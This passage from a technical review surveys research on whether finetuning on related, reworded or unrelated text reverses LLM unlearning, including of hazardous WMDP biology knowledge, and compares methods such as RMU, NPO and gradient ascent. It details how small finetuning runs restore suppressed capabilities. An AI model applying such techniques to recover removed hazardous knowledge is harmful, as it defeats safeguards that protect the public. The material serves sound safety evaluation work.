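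Other researchers disagree about how much the data's relevance matters. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that sorts finetuning data by relevance, also found that more overlap with the forgotten data made relearning more effective. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that most of the advantage of on-topic data disappears when every dataset gets the same number of finetuning steps and is scored at its best step. It also reports that shared wording matters more than shared topic.

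### When the result depends on the test

After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, the effect of finetuning on related data depended on the kind of test. Hu and colleagues finetuned an RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B on relevant text and tested it in two ways.

| Stage | Multiple choice | Written answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8% | 5.92 |
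| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After finetuning | 48.1% | 2.24 |

Recovery was 83% on multiple choice but only 9% on written answers. The multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. When the model had to write an answer, it mostly repeated a single token, as it had before the finetuning.

Even so, the RMU model seems to have retained the knowledge needed for written answers, but the layer RMU altered kept that knowledge out of its output. A variant of the attack that relied on knowing which layer this was raised the written score to 4.84, though multiple-choice accuracy was then only 40.3%. RMU would therefore look easy to reverse if tested only with multiple choice, but might look robust if tested only with written answers. Hu and colleagues did not finetune this model on unrelated text, so the gap between related and unrelated data is unknown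 for RMU on either test.

### Equal amounts of forgotten, retained and unrelated text

Xu and colleagues compared the data sources more evenly. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a small open model, unlearn research abstracts and code over 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then finetuned copies of the unlearned model on the forget set, on retained text of a similar kind, or on unrelated general text. For each source, they tried amounts equal to 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the forget set's size.

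| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data | Forget set minus unrelated, in recovery | Retain set minus unrelated, in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 85 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% | 88 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% | 49 points | 8 points |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% | 17 points | 13 points |

The forget set's main advantage here was that it restored accuracy with less data. A tenth of it restored slightly more accuracy than ten times as much unrelated text. But the full amount of unrelated text still recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, and accuracy was still rising steeply at that point. More unrelated text might have matched the forget set, but Xu and colleagues did not test larger amounts.

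They found the same order when they measured, layer by layer, how far the model's average activations had moved from the original model's. This distance was 31.7 after unlearning. The full amount of finetuning reduced it to 2.2 with the forget set, 7.5 with the retain set and 9.1 with unrelated text.

The forget set contains the tested text, so the 17 points partly reflect new learning. The retain set is a better stand-in for related data because it resembles the tested text without containing it. Its advantage over unrelated data was small, growing from nothing to 13 points as the amount of text increased. In either comparison, testing only one amount of data would have given a misleading picture of the gap.

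### Four kinds of forgetting

The high recovery from unrelated text may depend more on the state of the model than on the forgotten material. Xu and colleagues classify the results of unlearning by two criteria. Forgetting is catastrophic if the model's performance on retained material also collapses, and reversible if a limited amount of finetuning brings performance on the forget set almost back to its original level.

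| | Finetuning restores the forgotten material | Finetuning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| **Retained abilities mostly survive** | Reversible, non-catastrophic: common after a single request | Irreversible, non-catastrophic: the goal of unlearning |
| **Retained abilities collapse** | Reversible, catastrophic: common after many requests | Irreversible, catastrophic: common after many requests at a high learning rate |

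With 100 requests and a learning rate slightly below the one in the comparison of data sources, gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's accuracy to 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on retained text. Its score on school mathematics fell from 39.6% to zero. Finetuning on the forget set restored all three almost completely. When gradient ascent used a learning rate six times higher, the same finetuning brought accuracy on the forget set back to only 2.1%, but by then the model was useless for everything else too.

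The model that recovered 83% of its loss when trained on unrelated text had very probably lost most of its general abilities as well. Training on any coherent text could help repair those abilities. The model could then predict much of an abstract or a piece of code from its general knowledge of English and programming, whether or not it remembered that particular text. Some of the 83% is therefore likely to come from repairing general abilities rather than relearning the forgotten text. Xu and colleagues did not include a control model that could show how much.

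### Unrelated data after more selective unlearning

The results were quite different when unlearning left more of the model intact. Xu and colleagues combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the weights it rates as most influential. After 50 unlearning requests, they finetuned three models on a set of unrelated data equal in size to the forget set.

| Model | Original accuracy on the forget set | After unlearning | After finetuning on unrelated data | Recovery |
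|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 78.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3% | 48.5% | 53.2% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.4% | 42.6% | 49.8% | 21% |

Unlearning had also lowered accuracy on retained text by 6 to 14 points, a drop that is mild only compared with the collapse under plain gradient ascent. That accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points during the finetuning, so even these small recoveries may include some general repair.

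In a separate run on Yi-6B, finetuning on half of the retain set raised accuracy on the forget set from 37.8% to 46.9%, a recovery of 22%. Finetuning on unrelated data recovered 7%, but the 15-point difference does not isolate the effect of using related data. The two runs used different learning rates for unlearning, and the retain-set run used half as much finetuning data.

Xu and colleagues describe these results as "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without a collapse. "Seemingly" is needed because they do not report finetuning these models on any part of the forget set, and 10% of it was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The collapsed Yi-6B's forgetting would also have looked irreversible if tested with only the smallest amount of unrelated text, which left its accuracy at 0.02%. If part of the forget set can restore the WAGLE models too, it is far more effective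 than unrelated text at reversing their unlearning. If it cannot, neither kind of data restores much, and the unlearning is much stronger than usual.

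## Does closeness mean the same topic or the same wording?

Finetuning data can resemble a forget set in topic, wording or both, and most experiments vary the two together. Yoon, Hong and colleagues separated them in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using TOFU's invented authors. Finetuning on questions worded like the forgotten ones brought back the authors' names, but finetuning on other questions about the same authors did not. The evidence that wording matters is much weaker for hazardous knowledge, where some results suggest that topic matters.

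### The evidence for topic

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark partly to measure how relearning depends on the relevance of the finetuning text. Its relearning tests cover Harry Potter, the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, and RWKU, a set of facts about 200 famous people. For each, BLUR has finetuning texts at three levels of relevance, and none of the texts should contain the tested answers.

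| Task | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Passages about the character | Wizards and magic in general | Lorem ipsum |
| WMDP | Background text on the forgotten subjects | College biology | Lorem ipsum |
| RWKU | Films and celebrities loosely related to the forgotten people | Popular car brands | Lorem ipsum |

BLUR uses the same 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler text, for every task.

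The scores are ROUGE overlaps with the original model's answers, so a full return to those answers would score 1.

| Task and unlearning method | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
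| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that finetuning on more relevant text recovers more of the forgotten knowledge. The Harry Potter and WMDP results fit this conclusion well, but the RWKU results fit it less well. On RWKU, text about cars recovered almost as much as text about celebrities, and slightly more after NPO, even though cars have nothing to do with the forgotten people.

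### Equal steps instead of one pass

Yoon and colleagues argue that much of this ordering comes from how the comparison was designed. BLUR finetunes a model for one pass over each text, so longer texts give the model more updates. It also measures the score only at the end of the pass, although scores rise and fall during training. When they finetuned an NPO model on the WMDP texts, the medium-relevance text was ahead of the high-relevance one after two steps.

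They repeated the experiment with gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a KL penalty. This time they finetuned for the same number of steps on every text for a given task: 9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU. They scored the model after each step and kept the best result. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. Finetuning on medium-relevance text often recovered nearly as much as finetuning on high-relevance text, and on Harry Potter even lorem ipsum did about as well as either.

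Keeping the best step makes the comparison fairer, but it hides differences in speed, since a text that needs 25 steps looks as effective as one that needs five. The Harry Potter result is also hard to interpret, because mock Latin contains nothing about Hogwarts and may have raised the score by disturbing the weights or by partly repairing the model's ability to write ordinary answers. Such gibberish doesn't seem to work everywhere, since it recovered only 1% of the lost accuracy in the multiple-choice test on WMDP by Hu, Fu and colleagues. The new comparison therefore weakens the case that closeness means the same topic, but it doesn't yet show that closeness means the same wording.

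### The same authors or the same question

To measure similarity of wording, Yoon and colleagues count the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. This count is the Levenshtein distance, $d_{\text{Lev}}$. For strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ of lengths $|s_1|$ and $|s_2|$,

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

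The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not measure meaning. The phrases "born in Rome" and "born in Oslo" are each 12 characters long and differ by four substitutions, so they score 0.67. But "born in Rome" and "a native of Rome" score only 0.38, even though they mean the same thing.

They started with a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned about all 200 TOFU authors, and had it unlearn ten of them. The test asked for each author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. They then compared two kinds of finetuning data:

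- **Same authors, different questions.** These ask, for example, which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in. Their average similarity to the test questions is 0.2349.
- **Different authors, same question.** These ask, for example, for the full name of an author born in Taipei. They come from the retain set, and their average similarity is 0.4513.

An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name. The figures for one comparison show how much the two kinds of data differed.

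| Finetuning steps | Same authors, different questions | Different authors, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The rates move in steps of 10%, so the difference between 70% and 80% is probably a single name. The advantage of same-question data held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but finetuning on the same question brought all of them back. A control model that had never seen the ten authors produced none of their names after either kind of finetuning, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

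The questions in the same-author data include the forgotten names, but the model learns to give a fact about a named author, whereas the test requires it to recall the name from facts. This reversal may partly explain why the same-author data helped so little. If so, the experiment was a rather weak check on whether a shared topic helps. The same-question data share both the test's wording and its task, which is to name an invented author from biographical details. Both datasets are related to TOFU, so the experiment does not show what harmless finetuning would have done.

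Yoon and colleagues also use their measure to reinterpret BLUR's results. On Harry Potter, the high-, medium- and low-relevance texts have similarities of 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182 to the forget set. They say these tiny differences help explain why all three texts work about equally well. But every text across the three tasks scores between 0.17 and 0.23, and mock Latin scores about 0.18, so these scores may be little higher than those of any two unrelated sentences. On WMDP and RWKU, similarity falls in the same order as relevance, so we can't tell from those results which of the two explains them.

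Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, also found that finetuning on data about other TOFU authors can be very effective at recovering forgotten answers. They measured how much of a forgotten answer a model could complete by itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent, a Llama-3.2-1B model scored 0.033. One pass over data about the retained authors raised this to 0.392, while one pass over the forget set raised it only to 0.104. A control model stayed at about 0.06 after finetuning on the retained authors, so that data did not teach the answers.

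The retain set was nine times larger, however, so it gave the model more updates, which is the same problem as in BLUR. Results for RMU varied. Finetuning on retained authors raised one RMU model from 0.056 to 0.291, but another only from 0.035 to 0.039. Chen and colleagues also finetuned the second model on a reworded copy of the forget set, which raised it to 0.037. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because finetuning on the original forget set raised it only to 0.038.

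### Why similar data reverse unlearning

A short calculation shows what kind of similarity should matter. Write $L_F(w)$ for the loss on the forgotten answers and $L_D(w)$ for the loss on the finetuning data, both at weights $w$. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. One step of ordinary training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights the opposite way, to

$$w' = w - \eta \nabla L_D(w).$$

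For a small step, the change in the forget loss is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the weights:

$$L_F(w') - L_F(w) \approx \nabla L_F(w) \cdot (w' - w) = -\eta\, \nabla L_F(w) \cdot \nabla L_D(w).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and finetuning on $D$ makes the forgotten answers more likely. If they are at right angles, a finetuning step has almost no effect on those answers. When $D$ is the forget set itself, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative.

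The same reasoning applied to a single layer connects this to the model's activations. Suppose the layer multiplies its input activations $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For one token, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ describes how the loss changes with the layer's output. The dot product of the gradients for a forgotten token and a finetuning token is then

$$(\delta_F \cdot \delta_D)\,(x_F \cdot x_D).$$

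Both factors must be large in magnitude for the finetuning token to have much effect. Chen and colleagues point out that finetuning can change a weight only if the data activate that weight's input. Questions with the same form probably produce similar activations, and answers with the same form probably require similar corrections to the output.

Yoon and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity in their unlearned models by comparing average last-token activations and average gradients. By both measures, and for all three unlearning methods, the same-question data were much closer to the test questions than the same-author data were. The calculation predicts this result, but two finetuning sets per method are too few to show that gradient similarity caused the recovery.

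Any data whose gradients align with the forget set's should bring knowledge back, so the calculation does not favour wording over topic either. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a more general version of the argument to explain how text on a forgotten topic could do so. They note that this explanation agrees with the name-pair experiment, in which more strongly associated names were easier to recover. It does not cover RMU, or knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining.

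The approximation is also reliable only for a small step. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar prediction for a different pair of losses. When the two gradients pointed in opposing directions, a single step that reduced one loss raised the other. But relearning takes many steps, and the gradients change with each one. Most experimenters also use optimisers that rescale the update to each weight, so the movement no longer follows the gradient exactly. In one of Chen and colleagues' TOFU tests, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from an RMU model, while Adagrad, a rescaling optimiser, raised the model's score from 0.035 to 0.597 at the same learning rate.

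### Forgetting the sentence but keeping the name

Yoon and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the TOFU result. Many of the forgotten answers begin with nearly the same words, such as "The full name of the author born in", and end with a name. They call the shared words template tokens and the names keyword tokens, and they compare the model's average loss on each:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

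The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the model was losing the template faster than the names. Many examples in the forget set share the template, so they push the model away from the same words, whereas each name belongs to one author.

They then tested whether the unlearned model could still produce the names without any finetuning. They gave it a question and the opening of the answer, stopping just before the name. It completed the answer with the right name about 90% of the time, however long the unlearning had run. So the model had mostly lost the ability to begin the sentence. Finetuning on name questions about other authors restores that ability, and the model can then produce the forgotten name.

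Forgetting was even more fragile in models that Yoon and colleagues trained to answer the forgotten questions with "I don't know" or a similar refusal. These models stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but a few steps of same-question finetuning brought nearly all the names back. This fits the template explanation, since a refusal mainly changes how an answer starts.

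### Rewording the forget set

If unlearning acts mostly on repeated wording, removing the repetition should force it to act on the names instead. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test question in several ways before unlearning. One rewrite says that a known author was born in Kuwait City in 1956, then asks who the person was. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. In their examples, the answers keep their original wording.

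Rewording the forgotten questions with GPT-4o reduced their average similarity to the same-question finetuning data from 0.4513 to 0.2241. During unlearning, the loss ratio now approached 1, so the model lost names and template at about the same rate. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, same-question finetuning brought back no names. Supplying the opening of the answer still produced the right name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps, but never at later checkpoints. Rewording by Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, gave nearly the same protection as rewording by GPT-4o.

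The reworded questions also needed fewer unlearning steps, which reduced the damage to other knowledge. The next table shows the average of three measures: overlap with the correct answer's wording, the probability of the correct answer, and preference for true answers over false ones.

| Knowledge tested | Original forget set | Reworded forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
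| Retained invented authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |

In the last row, wording overlap on the retained authors improved greatly from a very poor starting point, rising from 0.10 to 0.41. But that is not far above the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues measured before Llama-2-7B had been trained on any of the authors. Even with rewording, the model seems to have lost most of what it had learned about the retained authors.

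The relearning test was also fairly easy for the defence, because Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set but kept the original form of the question in the finetuning data. An attacker could also vary the wording, for instance by finetuning on many differently phrased questions about other authors' names. The results do not show whether the protection would still work in that case.

Other researchers have tried to aim unlearning at the important words. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) separates words that identify the forgotten knowledge, such as names and dates, from structural words, and reports that the harm to retained knowledge comes from unlearning the structural words. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek et al., 2026) gives more weight to tokens where the model's predictions are spread over many possibilities, because those tokens tend to carry more information. Both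 methods are mainly meant to preserve general ability, but if the template explanation is right, they might also make relearning harder.

### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

TOFU is unusually likely to show an effect of wording because its test questions are nearly identical in form and the model learned the answers in a short finetuning run. Models learn hazardous knowledge, by contrast, during pretraining, from papers, textbooks and websites that express the same facts in many ways. The research papers in the WMDP biology forget set have no single sentence template for unlearning to suppress.

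Yoon and colleagues tried twice to test their explanation on knowledge from pretraining. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter and tested it on ten trivia questions. Finetuning on passages about Harry had little effect, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Finetuning on similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", had a strong effect and sometimes raised the score above the original model's. A score that high suggests the data also taught the model how to answer trivia questions, which the judge, GPT-4o, would have rewarded. The experiment had no control model to separate this effect from relearning.

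Their WMDP test used a few paragraphs from the biology forget set, taken from a review article about an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. They ran gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B with the forget set, then asked it five ordinary biochemistry questions about the article. Next, they compared finetuning on two texts. One consisted of sentences from the article, with the answers replaced by irrelevant words such as "caravans" and "kayaks". The other consisted of questions in the same form as the five test questions, but about unrelated things such as music and stars.

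The altered article restored almost all of the lost performance after about 24 steps, and the imitation questions restored much less. This is evidence that data can restore performance by resembling the forgotten text, not just by matching the format of the test. It doesn't separate wording from topic, though, because the altered article still names the enzyme and its variants and mentions a catalytic ion, so it is still partly about the same subject. The test was also very small, with only five questions and one unlearning method, and none of the questions concerned dangerous knowledge.

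Rewording may also be harder to apply to WMDP, because a developer who rewrote every document in the forget set would still miss whatever the model had learned elsewhere. *SHRED* (2026) reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget texts. It searched those texts for words of at least seven letters from the correct answers and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. Many of the matches were coincidental.

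More paraphrasing does not always improve unlearning, either. Sondej and colleagues generated 20 simple sentences paraphrasing the tested fact for each of 189 WMDP biology questions. They used only three per question because adding more made unlearning worse, probably due to the lower quality of the later sentences.

For WMDP, the clearest evidence on wording is the language comparison by Hu, Fu and colleagues, in which German text on relevant subjects recovered most of what the same kind of text in English did. German and English share some technical terms but very few sentence patterns, so if wording were the main cause, the German text should have done much worse. Both this study and Yoon and colleagues' WMDP test used models unlearned through gradient ascent, so the unlearning method does not explain why their results support different answers.

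## Can finetuning on unrelated data bring back what was forgotten?

Finetuning on unrelated data brings back most of the forgotten knowledge in some models and little or none in others. In one test, finetuning on school mathematics problems restored 92% of the accuracy on hazardous biology that a model had lost through RMU, but only 14% in a model trained to answer "I don't know". In another study, Wikipedia text restored nothing, although small amounts of text closer to the forgotten material restored everything. Nearly all of these figures come from multiple-choice tests, which can show that knowledge survived in the weights but not that the model can write it out.

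### Ten examples of general biology

The best-known result comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They took a published copy of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned the WMDP material through RMU, and trained a second copy to unlearn it through NPO with an added retain-set term. They trained a third copy to refuse questions about the material using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training. Then they finetuned each copy on ten examples from the WMDP retain set, which consists of general biology.

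| Training method | Hazardous biology score | After ten retain-set examples | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The original model scored 64.4%, so recovery for RMU is

$$\frac{61.6 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{31.7}{34.5} \approx 92\%.$$

The hazardous knowledge must have been in the model's weights already. The score rose 31.7 points on 1,273 questions, which means about 400 more correct answers, and ten general biology papers could hardly teach a model 400 facts about hazardous biology. The finetuning made three passes over the ten examples, one at a time, for a total of 30 updates. General repair does not explain the rise either, since RMU had barely lowered the model's MMLU score. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three copies recovered completely.

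Łucki and colleagues also finetuned on five examples from the forget set, which brought the RMU copy to 62.4% and the NPO copy to 47.4%. The forget-set and general biology runs used different numbers of examples, so comparing them doesn't fairly measure the gap between the two kinds of data. But for RMU the gap could only be small, because finetuning on ten general biology papers had already recovered all but 8% of the lost performance.

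### How unrelated is a biology paper?

Łucki and colleagues describe the ten examples as unrelated information because the retain set and the forget set do not overlap. By most other standards, the two sets are closely related. Both consist of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the retain set leaves out the forget-set papers and uses a keyword filter to exclude the topics of the test questions. The remaining papers are ordinary biomedical research, such as an article on drug treatments for a rare leukaemia. They share the forget set's field, its style and much of its vocabulary.

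For the NPO and DPO copies, the finetuning data was also in the same format as the test. Łucki and colleagues used a language model to turn the papers into four-choice questions, similar to those they had used for unlearning. Finetuning therefore trained these two copies to choose the right answer to biology questions, which is very nearly the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed.

The RMU copy was finetuned on prose, so format matters less there, but the name "retain set" is misleading because Li and colleagues used WikiText instead for RMU. RMU also damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology. It may well have disrupted how the model handles the ten biology papers too, in which case finetuning on them would directly reverse some of the disruption.

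Łucki and colleagues also finetuned the copies on WikiText, because it overlaps much less with the hazardous material. They plot the results for between 5 and 1,000 examples as a separate curve but quote no scores from it. The scores they quote for unrelated data, including the 92%, all come from the biology set, which is closer to the hazardous material.

### School mathematics problems

GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, is a much better example of unrelated data. It contains no biology, and its answers are worked calculations instead of a choice among four options. In 2026, a researcher working on a short project finetuned six unlearned copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The original model scored 73.2% on the hazardous biology questions.

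| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology, before and after | Recovery | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

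ILU is added to an unlearning method and should make the unlearning more stable under later finetuning. IDK-AP trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten material while preserving its answers to other questions.

The RMU result is the strongest evidence that unrelated data can undo unlearning. After finetuning on mathematics problems, the model's biology score came within four points of the original. Mathematics problems cannot teach a model about pathogens, and the model was not recovering from general damage either, because its MMLU score fell slightly during the finetuning.

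The result for gradient difference is much harder to interpret. Before finetuning, this model scored 24.9% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing, so the unlearning had ruined its performance on nearly every subject. Finetuning raised the MMLU score by 29.8 points and the biology score by 27.7. Training on any coherent text might have restored the model's ability to answer test questions, which would have raised its biology score along with the others. Some of the hazardous biology questions can also be answered from general knowledge, which this repair would have restored too. The mathematics problems did not teach the model biology, but the rise does not show that finetuning removed a specific block on hazardous knowledge.

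A loss of general ability could also hide some of the recovery. The IDK-AP model's MMLU score was already low, and it fell another 6.2 points during finetuning. If finetuning damaged the model while weakening the unlearning, the 5.2-point rise on biology understates how much the unlearning weakened.

The test covered only one base model, one unlearned copy per method and one set of unrelated data. With 1,273 questions, sampling error on each score is about 2.7 points either way, so the random choice of questions probably doesn't explain even the smallest rise. It is less certain that another copy made by the same method, or another finetuning run, would behave the same way. The researcher also finetuned the original Llama model on GSM8K as a comparison, but the write-up doesn't include its scores.

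### Twelve unlearning methods and three unrelated tasks

A larger study of the same base model confirms that unrelated data usually have some effect, but its results differ on which methods are most vulnerable. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on the hazardous biology questions. They finetuned each unlearned model on the forget set and on three unrelated tasks: GSM8K, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative (SST-2), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

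Finetuning on unrelated data and finetuning on the forget set both raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The forget set raised them more, despite much less training. Its runs had 100 updates of 4 examples each, or 400 examples, while the unrelated runs had 250 updates of 32, or 8,000 including repeats. The learning rate was the same. With equal numbers of updates and examples, the difference would presumably have been larger. But part of the forget set's advantage may not be relearning, because it is the closest possible data and can teach some of the answers afresh.

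Methods that withstood finetuning on the forget set did not always withstand finetuning on unrelated tasks, and vice versa. NPO, gradient difference and a simplified form of NPO generally resisted forget-set finetuning better than RMU did. After finetuning on unrelated tasks, however, NPO could lose more of its unlearning than RMU, as it did on the multiple-choice test. Among methods that train a model to reject questions, DPO resisted unrelated finetuning best but did not consistently resist forget-set finetuning. Fan and colleagues conclude that researchers should test both kinds of finetuning. They also found that models that resisted hostile prompts tended to resist forget-set finetuning, but the link with unrelated finetuning was weaker. A developer who tests only hostile prompts would therefore learn rather little about accidental recovery.

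The finding that RMU withstands unrelated tasks better than NPO contradicts the GSM8K test, in which RMU recovered 92% and NPO 48%. Differences between the models could explain this. The RMU model in the GSM8K test came from a different developer than the other five models, whereas Fan and colleagues made all their own models and searched over learning rates for the unlearning. Developers differ in how strongly and for how long they have RMU push the activations, so results from one RMU model may not hold for another.

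Fan and colleagues also used GSM8K during unlearning, as training data for an ILU-style addition to NPO. If the two ILU models in the GSM8K test had learned to withstand finetuning on GSM8K itself, their lower recovery may not extend to other unrelated data.

### When Wikipedia text restored nothing

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Dang and colleagues, who studied two methods related to RMU. Representational addition (RAd) trains the model to add a fixed direction to its activations for forget-set text at an early layer. Representational ablation (RAb) trains it to remove the component of those activations along a direction. The direction may be random or represent a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

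They finetuned Zephyr-7B models unlearned in these ways on three kinds of data: the forget set, the general biology or computing text of the retain set, and WikiText. A small number of examples from either the forget set or the retain set fully restored the forgotten knowledge, but WikiText did not restore it. They used the same LoRA settings as Łucki and colleagues and between 5 and 1,000 examples. With three passes over the data, the longest run had 3,000 updates, a hundred times as many as the ten-example run that undid RMU, so too little training is unlikely to explain why WikiText failed to restore the knowledge.

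Finetuning on WikiText left the unlearning in place, but finetuning on related data undid it, so the WikiText result doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Dang and colleagues say that their methods may only mask knowledge.

WikiText is an unusual kind of unrelated data, though, because Dang and colleagues had also used it as the retain set during unlearning. The models had therefore already been trained to process such text much as the original model did. The retain and finetuning texts came from separate parts of the collection but had the same style and range of subjects. The RMU model that recovered 92% had not been trained in this way on mathematics problems.

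Unrelated text has had weak effects elsewhere too. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues tested mock Latin, which restored nothing in several tests. Their claim that all of their benign data had some effect in reversing unlearning is therefore too strong for the mock Latin.

### Text on another forgotten subject

Dang and colleagues had the models unlearn hazardous biology and hazardous cybersecurity at the same time, which let them finetune a model on one subject and measure its knowledge of the other. The next table shows the biology scores of the four RAd models after finetuning on five forget-set texts from either subject. The original model scored 63.9%.

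| Direction used in unlearning | After unlearning | After five biology texts | After five cybersecurity texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% |

For the model with a random direction, five texts about computer security restored biology almost as well as five texts about biology did (84% recovery versus 87%). Dang and colleagues report that ordinary computing text from the retain set could also restore biology. Computing text is no closer to biology in subject than Wikipedia articles are, so distance in subject alone cannot explain why computing text restored biology and Wikipedia articles did not.

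The other three rows show that small samples can mislead. Finetuning on five biology texts did not restore the truthfulness model's forgotten knowledge, and its MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 47.4% in that run, so the finetuning may simply have damaged the model. An experimenter who tried only five related texts on this model would have concluded that related data do not restore forgotten knowledge either.

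An often-cited example of recovery from unrelated data has the same structure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes Deeb and Roger's finding that a model regained unlearned knowledge of business after finetuning on other subjects, such as chemistry. Chemistry questions contain almost nothing about business, but Deeb and Roger had applied the same unlearning process to both subjects.

"Unrelated" can therefore mean two things. The data may share no information with the forgotten answers, so any recovery must come from the weights. The data may also be outside everything the unlearning affected. A customer who finetunes a model to classify film reviews uses data unrelated in both senses, whereas the chemistry questions and the cybersecurity texts are unrelated only in the first.

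### Do the results conflict?

The studies differ in so many ways that most of their results can stand together.

| Source | Base model and unlearning | Unrelated data | Amount of finetuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B; RMU and NPO | General biology | 10 examples, 30 updates | 92% and 66% |
| GSM8K test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; six methods | School mathematics | Not stated | 14% to 92% |
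| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; twelve methods | Mathematics, film reviews, sentence pairs | 250 updates of 32 examples | Some, but less than with the forget set |
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B; RAd and RAb | WikiText | 5 to 1,000 examples, 15 to 3,000 updates | None |

The first and last rows don't contradict each other, because they concern different data. Dang and colleagues also found that the knowledge came back when they used general biology, as in the first row. The two groups used the same base model and finetuning settings, and they agree about neighbouring text.

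The GSM8K test and the WikiText result are harder to reconcile, since both used data far from biology and both included methods that work on activations. Any of three differences could explain the conflict. RMU steers activations towards a fixed target, while RAd and RAb alter the original activations. The base models were also different. Finally, WikiText was the retain set for RAd and RAb, while nothing suggests that mathematics was the retain set for the RMU model. This last difference seems the most promising explanation, because it would also fit the recovery from computing text. But neither study finetuned the same model on both mathematics and WikiText, which would have settled the question.

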